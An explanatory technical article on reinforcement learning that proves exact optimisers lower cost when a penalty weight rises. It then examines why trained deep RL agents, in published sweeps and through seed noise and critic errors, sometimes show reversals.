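# Why deep reinforcement-learning policies violate predicted monotone responses to reward changes

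## What does theory predict when a reward weight is raised?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The goal of training is to maximize the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network chooses the actions.

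Most tasks involve more than one concern. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that should keep both travel time and fuel costs low. Designers commonly score each concern separately, multiply each score by a number called the reward weight, and add the results into a single reward. The weight is one of the few direct controls a designer has over what a trained agent does.

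A designer who raises the weight on one component of a reward expects more of that component, and one who penalises an outcome more heavily expects less of it. Both expectations provably hold for an agent that maximises its reward exactly, and the proof is short. Agents trained with neural networks sometimes do the opposite, and this result then helps narrow down the possible causes.

### Returns and penalties

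A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The same definition works for one component at a time. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of the task reward r under policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected discounted sum of a cost c. These are the component returns. If the designer pays the agent r − λc at each step, then the expected return splits into two parts, because sums and expectations are linear:

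J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

The penalty coefficient λ ≥ 0 is the amount of task reward that the designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost. In constrained problems, where the designer sets a limit on J_c, λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that fixing λ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with −λ as the weight on cost. In a typical use, described in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the algorithm updates the policy quickly and raises λ on a slower timescale until the agent meets the limit. This procedure makes sense only if raising λ lowers the cost.

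### The monotone prediction and its proof

If π₁ and π₂ are exact optimal policies for penalty coefficients λ₁ < λ₂, the monotone prediction is that J_c(π₂) ≤ J_c(π₁).

Since π₁ is optimal at λ₁, it scores at least as well there as π₂. Since π₂ is optimal at λ₂, it scores at least as well there as π₁:

J_r(π₁) − λ₁J_c(π₁) ≥ J_r(π₂) − λ₁J_c(π₂)

J_r(π₂) − λ₂J_c(π₂) ≥ J_r(π₁) − λ₂J_c(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels every J_r term and leaves

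(λ₂ − λ₁)(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)) ≥ 0.

The first factor is positive, so the second cannot be negative. A swap argument also shows this. If the policy at the higher penalty had the higher cost, swapping the two policies between the penalties would raise the sum of the two objectives, so at least one of the policies could not have been optimal.

Raising the penalty lowers an exact optimiser's cost, but it also lowers the task return or leaves it unchanged. This follows because the first inequality rearranges to J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂) ≥ λ₁(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)), and the right-hand side is at least zero.

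Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that the optimal objective, the reward and the cost are all non-increasing in λ. They worked with long-run averages, but the argument depends only on two numbers per policy, so it also holds for discounted sums. *Staying Alive* (2013), a paper on self-sufficient sensor networks, relied on their lemmas to search for the right λ in a discounted problem. Luo, Li and Pappas (2025) give a recent proof in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, where λ is the penalty for each transmission a sensor attempts.

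The proof does not require a simple environment or a smooth objective. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, had already pointed out that multipliers work for any real-valued objective over any set. His main theorem, as Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate it in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, is that any option that maximises the penalised objective also maximises the original objective among all options that use no more of the penalised resource. A policy that is exactly optimal at some λ therefore earns the most task reward available at its level of cost.

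### An example with three policies

Suppose that an agent has only three policies to choose from, with these component returns:

| Policy | J_r | J_c | Objective at λ = 0.5 | Objective at λ = 0.7 | Objective at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.4 | −6.0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Two policies tie when λ equals the difference in their task returns divided by the difference in their costs. Luo and colleagues use the same ratio to locate the points where the optimal policy changes. Here A and B tie at λ = (10 − 7)/(8 − 3) = 0.6, and B and C tie at λ = (7 − 2)/(3 − 0) ≈ 1.67. The exact optimum is A below 0.6, B between the two values and C above 1.67, so the optimal cost falls in steps from 8 to 3 to 0 as λ rises.

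Plotted against λ, each policy's objective is a straight line that starts at J_r and slopes downwards at rate J_c. The best attainable objective is the upper edge of these lines. That edge is convex, so its slope, which is minus the optimal cost, can only flatten as λ grows. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) uses this geometry to set a price on interventions for patients. Because the slope changes in only one direction, the optimal price can be found by bisection.

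Between the switch points, raising the penalty does not change the optimal policy. For example, B remains optimal as λ moves from 0.7 to 1.5. On such a plateau, even a tiny training error can push the measured cost up or down, so a small rise there is weak evidence of a serious problem.

At a switch point, the optimum is not unique. At λ = 0.6, A and B both score 5.2, so two perfect optimisers could have costs of 8 and 3 at the same weight. The prediction still holds, because it compares two different weights and is true whichever optimal policy one picks at each. A designer who wants a cost of exactly 5 cannot get it from any one of these policies, but choosing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gives an expected cost of 5 and an expected task return of 8.2. Beutler and Ross proved that, in their setting, meeting a cost limit never requires more than a random mixture of two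 deterministic policies.

### What changes when the policies are imperfect

Training rarely delivers an exact optimum. Let the suboptimality gap ε be the amount by which a learned policy's objective falls short of the best attainable at the same weight. Policy π₁ has gap ε₁ at λ₁, and π₂ has gap ε₂ at λ₂. Each of the two inequalities in the proof still holds if one subtracts the corresponding gap from its right-hand side. Adding them as before gives

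J_c(π₂) − J_c(π₁) ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂)/(λ₂ − λ₁).

When both gaps are zero, this reduces to the monotone prediction. A reversal, where the cost is higher at the larger of two penalty weights, therefore proves that at least one of the two policies is suboptimal. Multiplying the observed rise in cost by the difference between the weights gives a lower bound on ε₁ + ε₂, which a researcher can compute without knowing the optimal policy.

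Suppose that in the example training produces B at λ = 0.5 and A at λ = 0.7. The table shows that, at each weight, the policy produced scores 0.5 below the other. Cost rises from 3 to 8 even though the penalty went up, and this rise of 5 is the largest the bound allows, (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 5. The cost nearly tripled even though each run fell short of the best attainable objective by only about a tenth or less.

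The main problem is the denominator, the difference between the two weights. If the weights are moved closer to the switch point, to 0.59 and 0.61, and training makes the same mistake, each policy is suboptimal by only 0.05, about 1% of the best objective, yet the cost still jumps from 3 to 8. If the weights are instead 0.5 and 2, and each policy is suboptimal by 0.5, the bound allows the cost to rise by at most 0.67. Any two of the three policies differ in cost by more than that, so no reversal is possible. The number of reversals in a weight sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a reward weight) therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher spaced the weights, so a raw count is a poor measure of how badly training went.

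A cost curve without reversals can also come from very poor policies. For example, a training procedure that returned C at every weight would produce a flat curve, but C would fall short of the optimum by 4 at λ = 0.5.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The proof used four conditions:

1. The set of policies available is the same at both weights.
2. Each policy maximises the objective globally over that set.
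3. The objective is affine in the weight, meaning that it consists of a fixed part plus the weight times a fixed quantity, and all other terms stay unchanged.
4. The researcher measures the same quantity that the agent optimised.

Everett's result holds for any fixed set of policies, including those a given neural network can represent. A small network may perform badly, but an exact maximum over its policies still satisfies the monotone prediction, provided that the network and the environment are the same in both runs. Training a larger network at the higher penalty would invalidate the comparison, since π₂ might not have been available at λ₁.

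Global maximisation is a strong requirement because the proof compares π₁ directly with π₂, and these may be entirely different ways of doing the task. Suppose every small adjustment to B makes it worse. A training run that starts near B can then stay there at λ = 0.5, even though A is better, and the first inequality fails. Brooks and Geoffrion noticed that Everett had also implicitly assumed that a maximum exists. Where policies can approach the best value but never reach it, the bound with ε applies, and the gaps can be as small as one likes.

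The requirement that the objective be affine in λ is less strict. Any extra term that does not vary with λ, such as a fixed bonus for randomness in the policy, can be grouped with J_r and cancels with it, so the prediction for cost still holds. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number also preserves the prediction, because it does not change the ranking of policies. Clipping the combined reward to a fixed range breaks the cancellation, because the clipped reward is no longer a fixed part plus λ times a fixed cost.

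Measurement errors can easily be mistaken for violations of the predicted response. Consider an agent with γ = 0.8 that must choose between a cost of 1 now and a cost of 3 ten steps later, which has a discounted value of about 0.32. If the first option earns slightly more task reward, a large enough increase in λ moves an exact optimiser to the second option. J_c then falls from 1 to 0.32, as predicted, but the undiscounted cost per episode rises from 1 to 3. Averaging over a limited number of episodes also adds sampling error, so a small measured rise may not reflect a rise in J_c.

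### Returns move in order, actions need not

The prediction concerns totals over the agent's whole course of action. A higher penalty does not necessarily make the agent act more cautiously in every state, even when its policy is exactly optimal.

The three policies from the example show why. Suppose the agent starts in front of two doors. The right door leads to outcome B, and the left door leads to a second choice between outcomes A and C, with all returns measured from the start. The optimal agent goes left to reach A at λ = 0.5, right to reach B at λ = 1, and left again to reach C at λ = 2. The total cost falls from 8 to 3 to 0 as predicted, but the first action switches from left to right and back. Neither door is the cautious one, because the outcome of going left depends on the agent's next choice.

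Economists and operations researchers have worked out conditions under which optimal actions change monotonically with a reward weight. The classical condition, supermodularity, requires that when actions are ranked by caution, the advantage of a more cautious action over a less cautious one, counting everything that happens afterwards, never shrinks as λ rises. A theorem of Donald Topkis then guarantees that an optimal action can be chosen at each λ so that the choice never becomes less cautious. Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon gave a weaker condition, single crossing, which requires only that once the more cautious action is at least as good, it stays so as λ rises further. The doors example violates even single crossing, because the advantage of left over right changes sign twice, from 3 at λ = 0 to −2 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 2.

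Such conditions are hard to satisfy in practice. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) studies the closely related question of when the optimal action increases with the state. The textbook answer requires both the rewards and the transition probabilities to be supermodular, but Krishnamurthy notes that many applications do not meet this requirement. His examples include S-shaped rewards, for which he substitutes a weaker condition that compares only neighbouring actions. For queueing and inventory problems, *Effects of System Parameters on the Optimal Cost and Policy* (Vercraene, Gayon and Karaesmen, 2018) derives sufficient conditions for predicting how the optimal policy shifts when costs or other parameters change.

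For returns, this structure holds without extra assumptions if we rank whole policies by J_c instead of ranking actions. As λ rises, the advantage of a low-cost policy over a high-cost one grows at a constant rate equal to the difference between their costs. A reversal in the theorem's sense therefore means that the expected discounted cost of collisions over the whole drive rises when a researcher raises the collision penalty. Seeing the car brake less at one junction does not establish this.

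### Rewards with several components

Many rewards have more than two parts. Let V(π) be the list of component returns and w the list of weights, so that the objective is the weighted sum w·V(π). Let V₁ and V₂ be the component returns of exact optimal policies at weights w₁ and w₂. Adding the two optimality inequalities as before gives

(w₂ − w₁)·(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0.

When the change in each weight is multiplied by the change in the matching return, the sum of the products cannot be negative. Convex analysis uses the same inequality to define a monotone operator, as *An additive subfamily of enlargements of a maximally monotone operator* (2015) sets out. With imperfect policies, the lower bound on the sum drops from zero to −(ε₁ + ε₂). Similarly, *Fixed points in the family of convex representations* (2008) observes that monotonicity fails in general when the set of exact slopes of a convex function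 is enlarged to include slopes that are correct only to within ε.

The inequality restricts a sum, so an individual component's return can move in the opposite direction to its weight. Suppose one policy has returns (5, 5, 0) and another has (3, 0, 5). With weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the first policy scores higher, by 3.0 to 2.6. With weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the second scores higher, by 3.9 to 2.0. The first component's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.3, but its return fell from 5 to 3, even though each policy is exactly optimal for its weights. This happened because the third component also gained weight, and the policy with the higher return on the third component has a lower return on the first.

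Theory guarantees how a single component's return responds only when the other weights keep their ratios to one another. If the other weights do not change, the sum has just one non-zero term, and raising the component's weight cannot lower its return. If the other weights all change by the same positive factor, dividing all the new weights by that factor restores the others to their old values without affecting which policy is optimal. Only the chosen component's weight relative to the others then matters. Going from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is a valid test of the first component because the second and third weights remain equal to each other.

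The same adjustment applies to a reward with only two parts. If a designer doubles the weight on a cost but triples the weight on the task, the effective penalty coefficient falls by a third, and an exact optimal policy may incur more of the cost.

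## How often do trained agents break the prediction?

A much larger penalty coefficient usually lowers a trained agent's cost, as predicted. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring coefficients, and existing studies do not give a reliable rate of reversals. Researchers ran most of their coefficient sweeps to tune or compare algorithms, and they tended to publish smoothed curves and averages instead of comparisons between individual coefficients.

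### A sweep over eight simulated tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated control problems with a cost signal separate from the reward. In four of the tasks (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1), a simple robot must move around safely. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a simulated body earns reward for running and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

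For each task they used 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They repeated every setting with 10 random seeds, which determine the starting network and the chance events during training, for a total of 2,000 runs of 35 million steps each. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that improves a policy in small steps. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of each run and smoothed the resulting curves.

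The smoothed cost fell as λ rose in all eight tasks. The smoothed return also fell in six, but in Push1 and Hopper it rose slightly over small ranges of λ. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across seeds with widely varying results caused these rises. In a first version of their study, which used smaller networks and only the four navigation tasks, they also found that return fell once λ passed the value at which cost met a limit of 25.

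If the rises in return are real, they show that some runs were suboptimal, because an exact optimiser's task return cannot rise when the penalty rises. Suppose the policy at the higher penalty λ₂ has both a higher return and a lower cost than the policy at λ₁. It is then better at every non-negative penalty, including λ₁, so the policy at λ₁ is suboptimal by at least the rise in return plus λ₁ times the fall in cost. We therefore know which of the two runs fell short, which we could not learn from an ordinary reversal.

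Spoor and colleagues' plot of return against cost for Hopper shows a further irregularity. The curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Exactly optimal policies cannot produce this shape. If a policy is optimal at λ, no other policy lies above the line of slope λ through its point on the plot, so the curve cannot get steeper as cost grows. Where the curve steepens, a random mixture of a lower-cost and a higher-cost policy would earn more return than the policy between them at the same cost. Some of the Hopper policies were therefore probably suboptimal, even though their costs changed with λ in the predicted direction. Smoothing could also have contributed to the shape.

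### What smoothing can hide

Suppose the average costs at five successive penalties are 60, 40, 55, 30 and 20. Cost rises by 15 between the second and third values. A three-point moving average gives 51.7, 41.7 and 35 for the middle three values, which removes the rise.

There is direct evidence that smoothing mattered in at least one task. Spoor and colleagues used the smoothed cost curves to find the λ at which cost should equal a chosen limit, then trained new agents at that λ. For Circle1 with a limit of 25, the curve gave λ = 0.8, but the new agents' average cost was only 4.75, possibly because the true cost drops abruptly near this λ. Smoothing turns an abrupt drop into a gentle slope, so the curve may show a cost of 25 at a λ where agents actually incur a different cost.

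The new agents also allow a small test without smoothing, because each task had two cost limits and therefore two values of λ. The table shows the velocity-task results with the reported standard deviations.

| Task | λ | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 1,980 ± 624 | 429 ± 199 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 1,292 ± 604 | 6.3 ± 6.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.53 | 4,334 ± 1,189 | 410 ± 319 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 2,669 ± 61 | 3.0 ± 3.8 |
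| HalfCheetah | 0.79 | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 284 ± 428 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 2,862 ± 67 | 4.8 ± 3.0 |
| Ant | 0.61 | 4,023 ± 982 | 506 ± 296 |
| Ant | 1.28 | −2,602 ± 6,697 | 0.5 ± 1.0 |

In all four tasks, both cost and return were lower at the higher penalty, as predicted. However, the penalties in each pair differ by a factor of two or more, so these results do not rule out reversals between penalties that are closer together.

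### How much suboptimality would a reversal imply?

The bound on reversals from the previous section gives the minimum suboptimality implied by a rise in cost. Two neighbouring values of λ in this sweep are 1 and about 1.21. If cost rose by 5 from the first to the second, the two policies together would fall short of their optima by at least 5 times the difference in λ, or about 1.06 units of return.

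Returns in the velocity tasks run into the thousands, so by the same calculation even a large reversal would imply a relatively small shortfall. For example, a cost increase of 100 between these two weights would imply a combined shortfall of about 21, which is less than 1% of a return of 3,000.

The implied shortfall also depends on where in the sweep the reversal occurs. Neighbouring values differ by about 0.02 at the bottom of the range and by about 1.75 at the top. A cost increase of 5 therefore implies a shortfall of about 0.11 at the bottom and 8.7 at the top, about 80 times as much.

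These figures are only approximate for this study, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost during training. At each update, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network most increases a given quantity. They multiplied the cost gradient by a factor β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, so that λ = 1 gives the two gradients equal length in every task. The effective penalty is therefore λβ, and β changes during training and between runs.

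Suppose β settles at 1.3 in the run with λ = 1 and at 1.0 in the run with λ = 1.21. The effective penalties are then 1.3 and 1.21, so the run with the larger λ has the smaller effective penalty, and even an exact optimiser could have a higher cost in that run. The two signs of suboptimality described earlier, a higher return at a lower cost and a dent in the trade-off curve, avoid this problem because they do not depend on the exact penalty.

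The agents also optimised a different quantity from the one the researchers measured. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, while the costs of several hundred in the velocity tasks appear to be undiscounted totals over an episode. But in steady running, the policy with the higher cost on one measure will usually have the higher cost on the other.

### Fixed and adaptive multipliers

Spoor and colleagues compared the fixed multipliers with two methods that adjust λ during training. Gradient ascent raises λ in proportion to how far the cost exceeds its limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. PID control normally responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change, but they set the coefficient on the rate of change to zero. Gradient ascent often made λ oscillate, and neither method was consistently better. With a limit of 25, for example, gradient ascent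 exceeded the limit in Ant (27.8, versus 18.6 for PID control), and PID control exceeded it in Walker2d (29.8, versus 22.6 for gradient ascent).

An agent trained with a changing λ can show that a fixed-λ agent was suboptimal, even though it is not a point in a weight sweep. By Everett's theorem, a policy can earn more task return than an exact optimum at fixed λ only if it also incurs more cost. In the first version of the study, updating λ by gradient ascent matched the best fixed λ in Circle1 and Goal1 and did better in Button1 and Push1. Smoothing affects this comparison too, but the results suggest that the fixed-λ agents in Button1 and Push1 had not reached their optima.

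Ant is a more extreme case. At λ = 1.28, the fixed-λ agents had an average return of −2,602 and a cost of 0.5. Agents trained with gradient ascent had a return of 3,387 and a cost of 27.8. For the fixed-λ agents to be better on their own objective, each unit of cost would have to be worth about 220 units of return. The large standard deviation suggests that some of the ten runs failed badly and pulled the average down. Because the cost was very low, the comparison across penalties still looked orderly, and a search for cost reversals alone would miss this failure.

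### One agent that takes the weights as input

A sweep normally requires a new training run for each weight. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input, so a user can change them after training. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents respond to the weights in the intended direction, a property called controllability.

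The study trained a version of PPO on Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes in one world, and a simplified multiplayer battle game (MOBA) in which two teams of five agents try to destroy each other's base. Each game has three reward components, whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The study then ran one agent per game at 30 equally spaced sets of weights and recorded the average discounted return of each component.

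De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured the response with Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the 30 settings by a component's weight and again by that component's return, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Game | Component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.874 |
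| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.056 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eating the remains of other snakes | −0.655 |

Six of the nine components responded clearly in the intended direction. The weights on towers and food had no clear effect. Raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains (the "corpse objective") tended to reduce the return from that objective.

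Two common measures of multi-objective agents, hypervolume and expected utility, do not detect this kind of failure because they depend only on the results themselves, not on which weights led to each one. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that are no better than at least one of the agent's results, down to a chosen reference point. Expected utility is the average, across sets of weights, of the best score that any of the agent's results achieves under those weights.

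For example, suppose an agent can produce returns of (10, 0) or (0, 10). A user who chooses weights (0.9, 0.1) wants the first outcome, and one who chooses (0.1, 0.9) wants the second. If the agent always delivers the wrong one, each user gets a weighted return of 1. Expected utility is still 9 in both cases, because the better outcome is among the agent's results. The hypervolume is also the same as for an agent that gets both right.

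The experiments support this. In Snake, the preference-conditioned agent had an expected utility of 1.971, while an ordinary PPO agent that ignored the weights had 1.990. In the battle game, the ordinary agent's hypervolume was more than three times that of the preference-conditioned agent. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also measured how closely the direction of the returns matched the direction of the weights, using cosine similarity, and both agents scored 0.783 in Snake.

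Rank correlation measures the overall trend, so it can be high even when there are many small reversals. If 30 settings in order of weight have returns ranked 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, the return moves the wrong way in 15 of the 29 steps between neighbours, but the rank correlation is 0.993. De las Heras Molins and colleagues mention Kendall's rank correlation as an alternative, which is more closely related to counting reversals because it depends on the share of all pairs that are in the wrong order. In this example, 15 of the 435 pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's correlation is 0.93.

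### What correlation should exact optima have?

The controllability measure relies on the assumption that each component's return rises with its own weight. The theorem guarantees this only when the ratios between the other weights stay fixed (see the previous section), and they may not stay fixed across these 30 settings. A correlation below 1 is therefore not evidence that training failed.

A clearly negative correlation is much harder to explain this way, because exact optima have an overall rank correlation of at least zero when the weights are drawn uniformly at random. To show this, we can group together all the draws in which the other two weights have the same ratio. Within a group, raising the chosen component's weight never lowers its return, or that return's rank among all the draws, so the correlation is zero or positive. The chosen weight also has the same distribution in every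 group, so differences between groups cannot make the overall correlation negative.

Thirty evenly spaced settings only approximate uniform draws, and chance can push a measured correlation slightly below zero, so the −0.160 for food is compatible with exact optimisation. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the −0.655 for corpses, because a value this extreme would occur less than once in a thousand times if the weight and the return were unrelated.

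However, Snake does not fully meet the conditions of the theorem. Each world contains 256 snakes that share one network and the same reward weights. Changing the weights also changes how the other snakes behave, including how often they die and leave corpses to eat. Even if each snake responded perfectly to the others, its return from corpses could fall as the weight on corpses rose. The battle game has the same problem. Tetris is the only one of the three with a single agent and an unchanging environment, and all three of its correlations were at least 0.695.

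The size of the rewards may matter as well. A snake receives 0.01 for eating a corpse, 0.1 for eating food and −1 for a fatal collision. At equal weights, missing ten corpses lowers the total reward by 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for one collision. An agent can therefore get the corpse component badly wrong with little effect on its total reward. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design.

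The agents in the table were also not a random sample. For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents and chose one based on its performance in the game and its return at equal weights. Neither criterion measures how an agent responds to changes in the weights. The results show that a well-performing agent can respond in the wrong direction, but they don't show how many of the other 29 Snake agents would have done the same.

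### Sweeps with other kinds of training

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, used a much wider range of penalties, from 0.00001 to 100 in factors of ten. Their agents controlled five simulated robots and were penalized for the average torque applied to the motors. Penalties of 1 or more usually led to less torque and less task reward than penalties of 0.1 or less. Hu and colleagues describe this as a likely trend and not a reliable rule.

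Their training method combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and breeds new ones from the best. The reinforcement learner's reward included the torque penalty, but the evolutionary algorithm selected policies by task reward alone. Most of the learner's training data came from this population. At penalties of 1 and above, torque sometimes fell early in training and then rose again. In HalfCheetah it rose between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps. This rise shows that the system as a whole was not maximising the penalised reward, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a monotone response from it. The rise is not itself a reversal, because it happened over time at a fixed penalty and the theorem compares different penalties.

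Because of the wide spacing, reversals at the top of this range are far more informative than those at the bottom. Between λ = 10 and λ = 100, a rise of just 0.01 in average torque would imply a combined shortfall of about 0.9 units of reward per step. Between 0.00001 and 0.0001, even a rise of 0.5, which exceeds the torque limit of 0.4, would imply a shortfall of only 0.000045 per step. At such small penalties, torque barely affects the agent's reward, so the measured torque can move in either direction.

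In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that repeatedly chooses λ from a small set of values to meet a cost limit. Raising the limit should have a similar effect to lowering the penalty. The paper tests limits of 5, 20 and 40 on four tasks, with three seeds each. In all four tasks, the average cost rose with each increase in the limit, and the reward rose or stayed the same.

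This orderly pattern is easy to miss because Chemingui and colleagues report cost divided by the limit. In the DroneRun task, that ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.41 when the limit rose from 5 to 20, but the actual cost rose from 3.4 to 8.2. All the agents for a given task learned from the same recorded data, whereas in ordinary training the penalty affects what experience the agent collects. Learning from the same data may make the response more orderly, but four tasks and three seeds are too few to be confident.

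*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their history of interaction, without changes to the network. The method predicts the immediate cost of each action and uses λ to make actions with higher predicted costs less likely. The paper proves that, for a given history, the expected predicted cost never rises with λ, and that it falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across the agent's actions.

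Kwon and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers a single decision, not the whole episode. Suppose an agent can either incur a cost of 1 now or incur no cost now and a cost of 3 later. At λ = 0 it chooses each option half of the time, and its expected total cost is 2. At λ = 1 it chooses the option with no immediate cost about 73% of the time. The expected immediate cost falls from 0.5 to 0.27, but the expected total cost rises to about 2.46. Although the agent responds as designed, the episode cost violates the monotone prediction because the method accounts for only one step of cost.

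In their experiments, Kwon and colleagues started λ at zero and adjusted it after each episode. The average episode cost was lower than with the method without the penalty in all five environments, and the final return was lower in four. The penalty therefore usually had the intended overall effect, but comparing an adaptive λ with no penalty does not show how results differ between two fixed values of λ.

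### Seed noise and false reversals

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different costs. This variation produces apparent reversals even when the penalty works as predicted. If λ has no effect on cost over some range, the measured averages at two neighbouring weights differ only by chance, and about half of the comparisons will go the wrong way. With 25 weights there are 24 neighbouring pairs, so a flat response would produce about 12 apparent reversals.

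These 24 comparisons are not independent, because an unusually high average at one weight creates a rise just before it and a fall just after it. The number of reversals therefore varies less than the number of heads in 24 coin tosses would. If the response were flat, the probability of 8 or fewer reversals would be roughly 1%, whereas a coin-toss calculation would give about 8%. A researcher who used the coin-toss figure could fail to notice that the penalty was working.

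False reversals are also common when the true cost falls. Suppose it drops by 10 at each of the 24 steps, for a total of 240, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 40. With 10 seeds per weight, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 18, so the measured cost would rise at about 29% of the steps, or about seven times per sweep.

The actual variation can be much larger. For HalfCheetah at λ = 0.79, Spoor and colleagues report an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. If that standard deviation is the spread across their ten seeds, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 191, so a rise of 150 between neighbouring weights could easily be due to chance.

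Comparing weights further apart makes false reversals less likely, because the expected change in cost grows while the noise doesn't necessarily grow. But a wide comparison can miss a real reversal between the two weights, so it cannot replace a fine sweep with enough seeds. In the example with a true drop of 10 per step, cutting the chance of a false reversal at each step to 5% would take about 87 seeds per weight, almost nine times as many as Spoor and colleagues used.

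## How do neural-network approximation and local optima cause reversals?

Seed noise can make a measured cost move in the wrong direction, but the true component returns can reverse only if a learned policy is worse than the best one available. A small network can represent only some policies, but this limit cannot cause a reversal on its own because, as noted earlier, the monotone prediction holds for any fixed set of policies.

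### What a limited network does not do

In the earlier example, the task return and cost were (10, 8) for policy A, (7, 3) for B and (2, 0) for C. Suppose the network cannot represent B. A and C tie at λ = (10 − 2)/(8 − 0) = 1, so a run that finds the better of the two has a cost of 8 below λ = 1 and 0 above it. At λ = 1.5 the agent scores 2 with C instead of the 2.5 it would score with B, but its cost still never rises with λ.

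Errors in estimating the objective do not always cause reversals. Suppose all three policies are available, but training overestimates C's objective by 3 at every weight. The agent then switches from B to C at λ = 0.67 instead of 1.67, and loses a lot of task return at weights between the two. But the cost still falls in steps, because a fixed error acts like an addition to J_r and cancels in the proof. A reversal requires an error that changes with the weight.

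A fixed error in the estimated cost is enough to cause a reversal, because λ multiplies the error. Suppose one policy has a task return of 5 and a cost of 3, a second has a return of 4 and a cost of 4, and training estimates their costs as 4 and 3. At λ = 0, the agent prefers the first policy because its return is higher. At λ = 2, it prefers the second, whose estimated value is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, compared with 5 − 2 × 4 = −3 for the first. The estimated cost falls from 4 to 3, as predicted, but the true cost rises from 3 to 4.

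### How critic errors flip a choice

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much return will follow. In Q-learning, the critic estimates the value of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

r − λc + γ × (the highest estimated value in the next state)

Changing λ changes the critic's target wherever the agent may incur a cost, now or later. The critic uses the same parameters for all states, so fitting the new targets also shifts its errors in states where the cost doesn't affect the target. If the errors for two actions differ by more than the gap between their true values, the agent can pick the worse action.

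Suppose that in some state, action X leads to a task return of 10 and a cost of 4, and action Y leads to a task return of 7 and a cost of 1. Y is better when λ exceeds 1.

| λ | True value of X | True value of Y | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 | Y | 1 |
| 1.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 | X | 4 |

At λ = 1.3, the true value of Y exceeds that of X by 0.9, but the critic overestimates X by 0.6 and underestimates Y by 0.4. This combined error of 1.0 makes the critic rank X above Y, so the policy chooses X and the cost rises from 1 to 4.

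Y's advantage grows by 3 for each unit of λ, so at λ = 3 the same mistake would require a combined error of more than 6. Small critic errors therefore cause reversals mainly when actions are nearly tied in value. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of language-model training, similarly argues that rewards based only on the final outcome leave many actions equally good. The choice of the best action then becomes very sensitive to small changes in estimated values.

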